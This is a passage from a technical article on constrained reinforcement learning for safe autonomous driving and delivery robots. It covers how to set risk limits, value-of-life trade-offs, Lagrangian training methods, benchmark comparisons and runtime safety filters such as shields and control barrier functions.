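| 5 per 1,000 on each trip | Middle | 380 s | 4 | People on the middle route |
| No collision on any trip | Slow | 420 s | 0 | Nobody in the model, but customers wait longest |

Moving from the coin toss to the middle route prevents only one collision per 1,000 trips. The larger effect is to shift the risk from people on the fast route, who no longer meet any robots, to people on the middle route, who now meet one on every delivery. Each robot on the middle route is less than half as dangerous as one on the fast route, but the people there bear all of the remaining risk.

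The designers could instead limit the harm on each street. Suppose the three routes share no streets, the overall limit is 5 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, and no single route may have more than 3 of them. The best policy then takes the fast route on 30% of trips, the middle route on 50% and the slow route on 20%. This causes 3 collisions on the fast route and 2 on the middle one, with an average time of 364 seconds. Spreading the risk this way makes the average trip only 4 seconds longer than with the coin toss.

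### Settling safety before time

Some designers may not want to name an acceptable collision rate. They can instead use a *lexicographic ordering*, which ranks policies by safety and uses travel time only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The delivery robot then takes the safer route, however slow it is.

Such an ordering violates the continuity axiom, on which the indifference points of Knox and colleagues depend. If driving ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash otherwise, it is worse than staying parked whenever p is below 1, even at 0.999999, because it carries some danger. It becomes better only at p = 1, where both options are safe and only driving reaches the destination. No value of p makes the two options equally good, and no finite crash penalty can reproduce this jump from worse to better.

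Like a limit of zero, the strict ordering forbids all travel if every route carries some risk and the robot is allowed to refuse. If the robot couldn't refuse, travel time would almost never matter, because two routes rarely carry exactly the same risk. The robot would choose a route with 4.000 collisions per 1,000 trips over one with 4.001, even if the first took an hour longer. Engineers cannot measure such small differences, so the choice would depend on errors in their estimates.

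Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study a softer version of lexicographic ordering in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. The designers set a threshold for every objective except the last, and treat all results that meet an objective's threshold as equally good on that objective. With a threshold of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the middle and slow routes tie on safety, so the robot takes the middle route because it is faster. The ordering still violates continuity, because the preference jumps at the threshold, but the robot can travel as long as some route meets the threshold.

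With a single threshold, the thresholded ordering gives the same result as a constraint unless no policy can meet the limit. Suppose ice raises the collision rates of the three routes to 30, 15 and 8 per 1,000 trips. No route then meets a limit of 5, so the constrained problem has no solution, while the thresholded ordering selects the slow route because it comes closest. A company might well prefer the robot to stay indoors, so refusing the trip has to be one of the options.

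The designers can also set a *slack*, which is how much worse than the best possible result they will accept. In Tercan and Prabhu's example about travel time, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack. A slack is awkward for safety because the limit loosens as conditions get worse. Suppose the robot may have up to 5 more collisions per 1,000 trips than the safest route. If the safest route has none in good weather and 8 on ice, the permitted rate rises from 5 to 13.

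Ranking safety rules by importance is more useful when the agent cannot obey them all. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a ranking for unavoidable accidents in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under this ranking, a vehicle should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission acknowledged doubts about even this ranking as a general rule, because damage to property might include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid.

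### What an hour is worth

A threshold removes the ban on travel, but someone still has to choose its level. One approach is to start from the trade-offs between time and risk that people and governments already make.

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*, and governments use it to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) put it at $11.6 million for 2020. The department's current figure, for 2025, is $14.2 million.

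Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could express every part of a driving reward in money instead of guessing the weights. At an assumed $20 per hour of travel time, $11.6 million equals 580,000 hours, or 66 years. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 per hour for local personal travel in 2024. At that rate, the 2024 value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, equals about 628,000 hours.

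This exchange rate gives little support to the delivery robot's shortcut. The fast route is better only if the average collision is less bad than 12,000 seconds of delay. At this rate, a death is as bad as 628,000 hours of delay, or about 2.3 billion seconds, so if even 1 collision in 180,000 were fatal, the deaths alone would make the fast route worse. By the same reasoning, a driving reward that penalizes a collision only as much as five seconds of waiting is unacceptable unless the collisions are trivial. So designers can accept that time and life are exchangeable and still reject most unsafe shortcuts.

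Governments have sometimes accepted a much lower price. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) estimate in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* that the higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, this time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third.

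Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that a state which adopted the new limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, and so valued a life at $1.54 million at most. Measured in hours, that is about a fifth of the federal figure for 2024. A designer who copied the states' choice would accept about five times as many deaths to save the same amount of time as one who used the federal values.

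The figure of 125,000 hours comes from the 21 adopting states for which Ashenfelter and Greenstone had complete data. They also tried to estimate the value of a life itself rather than an upper bound, but the results were very imprecise. The argument depends on the states knowing roughly how many people would die. If they underestimated the deaths, or gave in to drivers who disliked the old limit, their decision is weaker evidence about the value of a life. The figure also describes only what the states accepted, which may differ from what they should have accepted.

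Supporters of such trades still have a good case, even if all this is true. Every limit implies an exchange rate between safety and delay, even if nobody states it. For instance, choosing the slow route over the middle one adds 10,000 seconds of delay, or nearly three hours, for each collision avoided. Stating the rate makes it possible to treat different risks consistently. Suppose a city accepts 2 million hours of delay to prevent one death by a delivery robot, but refuses 100,000 hours to prevent a death at a junction. It could save more lives with less total delay by accepting more delay at the junction and less for the robots. Delay can also cause harm, for example to someone waiting for medicine.

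Designers can measure a trained agent's trade-off between safety and return before they choose a limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires built an agent that takes its cost budget as an input, so users can change the budget without retraining. They could then test it at several budgets and see how much extra return each increase brought.

### Risks that other people bear

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves. Most people who face a higher risk on a faster highway also arrive sooner. With the delivery robot, the customer gets the parcel two minutes earlier, but a pedestrian bears the risk. Knowing how much a pedestrian would pay to avoid that risk does not give a company the right to impose it, especially if the company pays the pedestrian nothing.

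The German commission's rules support this objection. They put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and require vehicles to drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. In unavoidable accidents, they forbid people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. The commission also refused to offset victims against one another, so killing one person to save several remains wrong.

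The commission did allow that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The commission was discussing emergencies, but the same test applied to routes would count against the fast route, because the pedestrians there would be safer if the robot went another way.

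But the commission accepted unavoidable residual risks as long as automated driving does less harm overall than human driving. It also wrote that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" when discussing whether people should be allowed to override an automated car. That remark concerns a driver's own freedom, however, and a company's wish for faster deliveries is a weaker reason to compromise safety.

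The law on careless driving also leaves little room for averaging. In Britain, the legal benchmark for human drivers is "careful and competent" driving, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A driver who ran a red light and hit someone could not argue in defence that the week's other trips were cautious, or that the time saved was worth more than the expected harm. In this respect, a duty of care is closer to a limit at every moment than to a limit on the average. It does not rule out all harm, however, since a careful driver may hit someone without being at fault.

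Supporters of trading time for risk can reply that most people are customers on some days and pedestrians on others, so over the years everyone gains time and bears some danger. That is a fair answer if the danger is spread widely, but not for a family who live on the fast route and never order anything. A reasonable compromise is to cap the risk that any one group bears, as the limit on each street does, and to allow trades between time and safety only below that cap.

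### Choosing a yardstick

Human driving is the obvious benchmark for setting the limit, but crash rates vary widely between drivers. Knox and colleagues use the rates for sober and drunk teenagers, which differ by a factor of 37, as very rough bounds on what American society accepts, because the law lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk.

The unit of measurement matters too. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars drive per *disengagement*, an event in which the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver who often takes over will lower this figure, making the car look worse, but may prevent collisions. Distance per collision counts a scratch the same as a death, while distance per death leaves out injuries.

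Regulators have mostly settled on a good human driver as the standard for safety. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

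The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, sets out three possible safety standards for self-driving cars. A car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The department proposes the first standard, which it considers stricter than the average driver standard, since the average includes people who drive while drunk, tired or distracted. It also calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

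Some respondents wanted a stricter standard because they thought "careful and competent" was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Evidence from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, gives them some support. The department cites research by the company that found its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. If the limit were the human rate in that comparison, Waymo's rate could rise more than sixfold and still meet it. These figures come from one operator on American roads, but they suggest that matching the average driver is too lenient a standard for the best current systems.

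The department's main argument against a stricter standard is that it would delay self-driving cars, which might save lives. Industry respondents added that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and one respondent feared that overcautious cars would provoke human drivers into aggressive driving. The argument about delay is strong if the cars replace less safe human drivers, but weaker for a delivery robot that replaces a courier on foot, who poses little danger to anyone.

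"Careful and competent" is also hard to turn into a number. The department proposes to test for behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and expects fewer collisions to follow. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to train as driving examiners. Officials can check such behaviour before a car goes into service, whereas they need many miles of driving to confirm a low collision rate. But a designer can't get the value of d in the constraint from a list of behaviours.

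A fleet could match the human collision rate by offsetting reckless trips with very cautious ones, but the reckless trips would still fail a test of careful driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and at making the roads safer overall through their use. A fleet that reduced total collisions but drove carelessly on one street would achieve only the second aim.

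## How is a policy trained to stay within a limit?

Most methods for training constrained policies adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. For the delivery robot, the multiplier and the route both keep changing, so engineers need either a way to make them settle or a method that doesn't use a multiplier.

### The multiplier method, step by step

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for many trips and measure its average safety cost.
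2. Subtract the limit from that average.
3. Multiply the difference by a *step size* and add the result to the multiplier, which may not fall below zero.
4. Improve the policy on the weighted reward, which is the ordinary reward minus the multiplier times the safety cost.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where λ is the multiplier, η the step size and d the limit.

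Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, so d = 0.005, and the step size is 500,000. Assume also that each round has enough trips to measure the collision rate exactly, and that step 4 always finds the best route for the current multiplier. The fast route's collision rate is 0.005 above the limit, so each round on it adds 2,500 to the multiplier, while the slow route's rate is 0.005 below the limit, so each round on it subtracts 2,500.

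| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 10 | +2,500 |
| 2 to 4 | 2,500 to 7,500 | fast | 10 | +2,500 each |
| 5 | 10,000 | fast | 10 | +2,500 |
| 6 | 12,500 | slow | 0 | −2,500 |
| 7 | 10,000 | fast | 10 | +2,500 |
| 8 | 12,500 | slow | 0 | −2,500 |

The robot changes route whenever the multiplier crosses the break-even penalty of 12,000, and it keeps alternating for as long as training continues. It never takes the middle route because no weight makes that route the best choice. From round 5 onwards, it averages 5 collisions per 1,000 trips and 360 seconds per trip, the same as the coin toss. The four extra fast rounds at the start raise the average over the first 100 rounds to 5.2 collisions per 1,000 trips, but this average approaches 5 as training continues.

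Engineers run into a problem when they stop training and install the resulting policy. The policy from round 7 takes the fast route on every trip and causes twice the permitted number of collisions, while the one from round 8 takes the slow route, which is safe but on average a minute slower than the limit requires.

Changing the step size does not fix this. With a step size of 50,000, the robot takes the fast route for the first 48 rounds, until the multiplier reaches 12,000. With a step size of 5 million, it changes route after one round, but the multiplier swings between 0 and 25,000. The right step size also depends on the units. If the designers measured time in minutes, the break-even penalty would be 200 instead of 12,000, and a step size that suited seconds would be 60 times too large.

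### Keeping the multiplier running

The engineers could save both policies and toss a coin before each trip to choose one. This is harder with a long training run, which may produce thousands of policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that storing every policy's neural network is impractical, and that averaging the numbers inside the networks is not the same as averaging the policies.

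Their remedy is to train one policy that receives the multiplier as an extra input, alongside the robot's position and sensor readings. During training, the algorithm tries many values of the multiplier, so the policy learns the best behaviour for each. Once the robot is in use, a program keeps measuring the safety cost, updates the multiplier by the same rule as before, and passes the new value to the policy. The robot then keeps alternating between routes, and its average safety cost stays near the limit.

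Fixed weights fail completely in the main example. A robot moves between a base and two sites, and it must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. If the robot chooses between its available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets the requirement.

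Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step at a site. If both sites are worth less than 1 point, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If one site is worth more than 1 point and more than the other site, the robot stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, every policy earns the same reward, so the reward can't be used to choose between them.

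A robot with a memory could meet the requirement without randomness by visiting the base, the first site twice, the base again, and the second site twice. The running multiplier provides this memory because it grows as the robot falls further short of its required time at a site. In a test with rounds of 10 steps, the policy switched between always leaving a site and always staying there. Neither behaviour alone meets the requirement, but the robot spent exactly one third of its time at the site on average.

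Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the ordinary multiplier method on the same problem. The multiplier passed the switching point about 8,000 rounds before the policy changed, because the network had to relearn its behaviour each time. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input has already learned both behaviours and can switch at once.

The published algorithm provably meets every limit in the long run with probability 1. Its average return falls short of the best permitted return by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a single measurement and the limit. A smaller step size tightens this bound but corrects violations more slowly. Suppose the delivery robot updates its multiplier after every trip. Each trip has either 0 or 1 collision, so B is about 1, and a step size of 10 keeps the loss within 5 seconds per trip. But the multiplier then rises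 by only 10 for each collision above the allowance. If it starts at zero, as published, it reaches 12,000 only after about 240,000 trips and 1,200 excess collisions. The designers could avoid most of these collisions by starting the multiplier at 12,000.

The method can also correct a mistaken estimate of danger. If the fast route turned out to cause 12 collisions per 1,000 trips, the running updates would reduce its share to about 42% of trips and bring the average back to 5. This works only if the company detects and counts every collision, including those nobody reports.

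### Damping the swings

Most training methods change a policy gradually, which makes the oscillation smoother. Suppose the robot takes the fast route with some probability, and each round of training changes that probability slightly. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the robot exceeds its limit, so it is highest just as the robot gets back to the limit. The probability therefore keeps falling until the robot is well below the limit, and it rises again only once the multiplier has fallen far enough.

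Control engineers know this pattern from devices that respond only to the accumulated sum of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore borrow a standard controller and set the multiplier to

λ = K_I × accumulated excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest rise in cost,

with λ held at zero or above. The first term alone is the ordinary method. The second responds immediately to a violation and fades as the cost returns to the limit, so the multiplier peaks earlier. The third raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, even if the policy is still within its limit. For the delivery robot, the second term would let the probability settle at one half, which is the coin toss.

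Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons, and touching hazards counts toward a limit. The ordinary method overshot the limit or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the second term damped the oscillations and reduced total violations over a wide range of step sizes in all four environments where they compared settings. A large step size also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot had little chance to learn its task.

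Belouadah and colleagues use a different correction in their method, CSPO. Whenever the policy exceeds its limit, CSPO adds an extra push towards safety. The more strongly a small change in the policy affects the cost, the smaller this push is, because a large one would overshoot. The push disappears as soon as the policy is within its limit, so it does not change which policy is best.

### Checking the limit at every update

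*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the limit to each update of the policy. The algorithm looks for a new policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

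current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d.

The prediction comes from trips the robot made under the current policy, so it is reliable only for similar policies. CPO therefore restricts each update to a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the current one.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route on 30% of trips, and the trust region lets that share change by at most 10 percentage points per update. The first update raises the share to 40% and the second to 50%. A third update to 60% would lead to a predicted 6 collisions per 1,000 trips, which is over the limit, so the algorithm rejects it and the share stays at 50%. If the robot started at 80%, no single update could bring it within the limit, and it would need at least three.

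In theory, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) comes close to meeting the limit at every update, but its calculations are slow in practice, and errors in the predicted cost can make the policy exceed the limit.

Hazra and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation. It penalises only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit, and estimates that average from a batch of trips. It also gives a small credit for costs below the limit, so that the incentive to be safe does not appear suddenly at the limit. The credit levels off, because otherwise the robot might stay far from danger and never reach its goal. Hazra and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty factor is sufficient if it is at least as large as the correct multiplier, which designers of a real system would not know in advance.

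### Tracking the remaining budget

All of these methods limit an average across trips. To limit the safety cost of every trip, the policy needs its remaining safety budget as an input, just as the electric car needs its battery level. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. Each trip starts with a safety budget, and the program subtracts the safety cost of every step. Once the budget falls below zero, each further step incurs a large penalty instead of its ordinary cost.

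In theory this penalty is infinite, but training on a computer requires a finite one, so the break-even calculation applies again. Suppose the limit is zero collisions, and a collision halfway along the fast route leaves 150 seconds to travel. The robot would choose the slow route only if the penalty for each of those seconds exceeded 81 points, instead of the usual 1.

Sootla and colleagues trained five policies with each method and tested each policy on 100 trips. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, policies trained with Sauté stayed within the budget on every test trip, while those trained with CPO or a multiplier sometimes exceeded it. On a double pendulum, the policies limited only on average performed well but dangerously from some starting positions and cautiously from others. A limit on every trip is meant to prevent cautious trips from offsetting dangerous ones.

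The results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where a few Sauté trips still exceeded the budget. Most trips earned about the same return as those of the multiplier method, but on a few the robot seemed to put safety ahead of its task, which lowered the average return. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 made violations rarer, but at 10,000 and above they became more common again, probably because such large numbers disrupt neural network training.

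On the double pendulum, when the researchers hid the remaining budget from the policy, it left much of the budget unused and performed the task worse. Policies they trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked for different budgets without retraining.

### Several limits at once

The Sauté experiments cover only one safety constraint, while a delivery robot may need limits on collisions, red-light violations and blocked pavements. The multiplier method can handle several limits by giving each its own multiplier, but if several multipliers are large, the combined penalties can outweigh the reward for finishing the trip.

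In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues adapted the method for video game characters after finding that hand-tuned rewards worked less well with each added requirement. Each of their costs is 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise, so designers can set a limit on how often the event may occur. They scale the weights on the reward and the costs to a fixed total, which keeps the updates stable. They also require the agent to succeed at its task often enough. While the agent is breaking a limit, the multiplier for this requirement also boosts the main reward, so the agent keeps learning the task.

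### Results on the standard benchmarks

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 and compared the methods available at the time. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in that comparison. Achiam had helped develop CPO, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against it.

Belouadah and colleagues ran a newer comparison on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They trained each method five times per task with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the return, then the safety cost, for the four navigation tasks. Each number is an average of the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training.

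| Task | Multiplier | Multiplier with controller | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Car, reach goals | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car, press buttons | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 23.4 |

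CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and the ordinary multiplier slightly exceeded it on two. CSPO stayed within the limit on all four, but its developers ran the comparison and chose a separate setting for navigation tasks.

The controller of Stooke and colleagues did much worse here than in their own tests. On the two goal tasks, it earned less than a third of the ordinary multiplier's return at a similar cost. On five other tasks, in which simulated bodies must move forward without going too fast, it was competitive with the ordinary multiplier and sometimes better. The controller has three settings to tune, so its poor navigation results may be due to unsuitable settings rather than the idea.

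These benchmarks are useful for comparing constrained methods, but they provide little evidence about whether a constraint works better than a fixed penalty. That comparison requires driving studies that include an agent with a fixed penalty.

### Fixed penalties and multipliers in driving

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard learning agent with one that uses a multiplier, at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The standard agent gains 50 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision, with smaller terms for progress, smooth driving and distance from other cars. The multiplier agent has a limit on a separate cost, which covers crashes, leaving the road, and coming close to vehicles or the road edge. In the table, a violation is a trip that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules,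 and a stalled trip is one that runs out of time.

| Traffic | Agent | Arrived | Stalled | Violation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed penalty | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 m/s |
| Ordinary | Multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 7.6 m/s |
| Dense, left turns | Fixed penalty | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Dense, left turns | Multiplier | 67.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% | 8.1 m/s |

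In ordinary traffic, the multiplier agent had about 40% fewer violations than the standard agent, but it stalled more often and reached its destination no more often. In dense traffic, it had fewer violations and reached its destination more often. These results are averages over three training runs, and the standard agent's violation rate varied widely between runs.

The fixed penalty was also a weak baseline. If only the points for arrival and collision count, driving has a positive expected return as long as fewer than half of the trips end in a crash. A larger penalty might have produced the same mixture of fewer crashes and more stalling. The study therefore shows that this constraint made driving safer than this penalty did, but it doesn't establish that constraints in general trade speed for safety more efficiently.

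The agent had a violation rate of 12.4% even though it was trained to meet a limit. The safety cost must stay within 0.2, and a crash adds 5 points to it, discounted by 1% for every tenth of a second until the crash happens. Even if closeness to other cars added nothing, the limit would allow crashes on up to 4% of trips without the discount, and on up to 11% if each crash were discounted over ten seconds. A regulator could not tell from the 0.2 alone which rate the designers had accepted. A limit is easy to check only if the safety cost counts something people understand, such as collisions.

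The same study tested a method that learns a separate multiplier for each traffic situation, so that safety in one situation cannot offset danger in another. In ordinary traffic, its violation rate was 13.6%, no better than with a single multiplier, and it stalled on 22.1% of trips. The system proposed in the study, which also corrects the car's actions while it drives, cut the violation rate to 4.5%.

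In the simulated city traffic of Hu and colleagues' 2025 study, adding a multiplier reduced collisions by much less, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the cost, the limit and the traffic.

A constraint can make a racing car much slower. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited two signs that a car is about to skid: how fast it rotates, and how far its direction of travel differs from the direction it is pointing. On the training track, an agent with multipliers took 104.6 seconds per lap, compared with 77.5 seconds for PPO, a standard learning algorithm without the constraint. After adjusting for lap time, the agent with multipliers broke the rotation limit less than half as often as PPO and the direction limit a quarter as often.

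Most of the safety advantage disappeared on a second track that neither agent had seen in training. The constrained agent broke the rotation limit almost as often as PPO, and it was slightly faster, at 50.1 seconds against 53.7. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, and PPO had no penalty for skidding, so the comparison cannot show what a well-chosen fixed penalty would have achieved.

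Leng and colleagues also built a system that combines multipliers with a precomputed racing line and extra rewards for following that line at speed. It had the fastest laps on both tracks, but on the training track it broke the rotation limit slightly more often than PPO. Constrained training therefore does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe, and engineers still have to measure its violations.

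### What the guarantees assume

Proofs that these methods work usually require a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. A limit of 0 collisions leaves no such room. The delivery robot's multiplier would still work with this limit, rising by 5,000 per round until it reached 15,000, when the robot would switch permanently to the slow route. But if the slow route caused 1 collision per 10,000 trips, the multiplier would keep rising by 50 per round indefinitely.

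The proofs also require unbiased or known costs. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives one of the strongest recent guarantees for agents that learn without restarting. Like Sauté, its algorithm adds the running total of violations to the state, but the penalty for further violations grows gradually and has a maximum slope. This avoids using multipliers, which keep changing the reward while the agent is still learning what its actions are worth.

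With high probability, the total violation after T steps grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks about tenfold when the agent learns for 100 times as long. However, Yu and colleagues assume a finite number of states, an exact safety cost for every action, and a known margin by which some policy can meet the limit, none of which describes a robot that learns from camera images on a busy street. The computing effort also grows in proportion to T to the power 2.5, so ten times as many steps need over 300 times the computation.

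In practice, designers estimate the safety cost from a limited number of trips. Suppose the delivery robot makes only 100 trips per round. On the fast route, 37% of rounds would have no collision, and after each of those rounds the multiplier would fall by 2,500, as if the robot had taken the slow route. With 1,000 trips per round, a round without a collision would be extremely unlikely.

The problem is much worse when harm is rare. If the limit were 1 collision per 100,000 trips, a policy that met it exactly would have no collisions in 99% of its 1,000-trip rounds. Each clean round would lower the multiplier slightly, and a single collision would raise it by 99 times as much. Between collisions, the multiplier would contain almost no information about how dangerous the current policy was.

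Many algorithms train a second network to predict the safety cost of each action, which lets them learn from every step. These predictions can be wrong, so the intersection study trained two such networks and used the higher prediction to avoid underestimating the danger. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their correction works less well when costs are rare or change abruptly, because the algorithm can't accurately measure how changing the policy affects the cost.

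### Violations during training

A policy that ends up within its limit may have exceeded it many times during training. In the delivery example, the robot takes the fast route in each of the first five rounds. With 1,000 trips per round, it has 50 collisions before it first changes route, twice as many as the limit allows for 5,000 trips.

This is partly because many of the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, as Stooke and colleagues explain. The policy can therefore stay in violation for a long time before the penalty takes full effect. Faster corrections shorten these periods but do not remove them. On three of the movement tasks, CSPO took an average of about 2 to 7 rounds of training to get back within the limit after a violation.

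Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté does not prevent violations during training either, though it aims to prevent them on every trip afterwards. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), proposes changing the budget during training, either with a controller similar to the one for multipliers or by learning which budget to set. The paper argues that a suitable schedule can reduce violations during training, but that is not enough if a single violation could injure someone. The early rounds of training for a delivery robot should therefore take place in a simulator or on a closed test course.

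## How can a limit be enforced while the agent is moving?

Engineers can add an *action filter*, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. Training alone does not give this protection. A delivery robot that meets a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips can still have 5 collisions, and it may exceed the limit on unfamiliar streets. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained simulated cars on either a roundabout or an intersection and tested them on both. Their safest policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other.

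A filter leaves the choice of route to the policy, but it can change which route is best. Suppose a filter prevented eight of the ten collisions on the delivery robot's fast route, and its braking added 30 seconds. The fast route would then take 330 seconds and cause 2 collisions per 1,000 trips. It would meet the limit of 5 without a coin toss and be 50 seconds faster than the middle route. Whether a route is an unsafe shortcut therefore depends partly on how the robot drives along it.

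Filters apply a limit at every moment instead of on average. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that these filters, also called shields, treat the policy as a black box and intervene only when the agent would otherwise violate the limit. Engineers can therefore check the filter without understanding the policy's neural network.

### Permitting only actions that can be followed safely

An action can be harmless now and still make a later accident unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge. Their shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe whatever happens next.

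Engineers first write the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next". They also build a coarse model of the surroundings, which lists the possible results of each action but needs no probabilities. A program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, even if the surroundings always respond in the worst possible way. The shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of this set.

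Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second, and after each change it must leave the valve alone for three seconds. Up to 6 litres can therefore flow in before the agent can close the valve, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. A robot approaching a kerb has a similar problem, because it cannot stop at once.

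The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the agent's choice afterwards. In the second case, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the first one it permits. Even the simple water tank leads to a game with 602 states, so shielding probably suits simple rules and coarse choices better than steering through a crowd.

### Limiting how fast the agent approaches danger

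A *control barrier function* is better suited to continuous actions such as steering and braking. It is a number, h, that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For a robot near a pillar, h can be the distance between them minus a safety margin. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use the standard condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

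where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from the boundary may approach at up to 1 m/s, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.25 m/s. A robot that always meets the condition never crosses the boundary.

Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the boundary, and the policy proposes moving at 1.5 m/s towards the pillar and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the pillar to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can continue past the pillar.

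This condition covers only the next step, but a real vehicle needs time to brake. If α is 2 per second, the condition lets the robot travel at 2 m/s when it is 1 metre from the boundary. But if its brakes slow it by only 1 m/s each second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it will break the condition a moment later however hard it brakes. Xu and colleagues tested five filters that look only one step ahead, and cars collided under all five. Every collision came after a step in which the filter had found no action that met its condition.

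### Keeping a fallback plan ready

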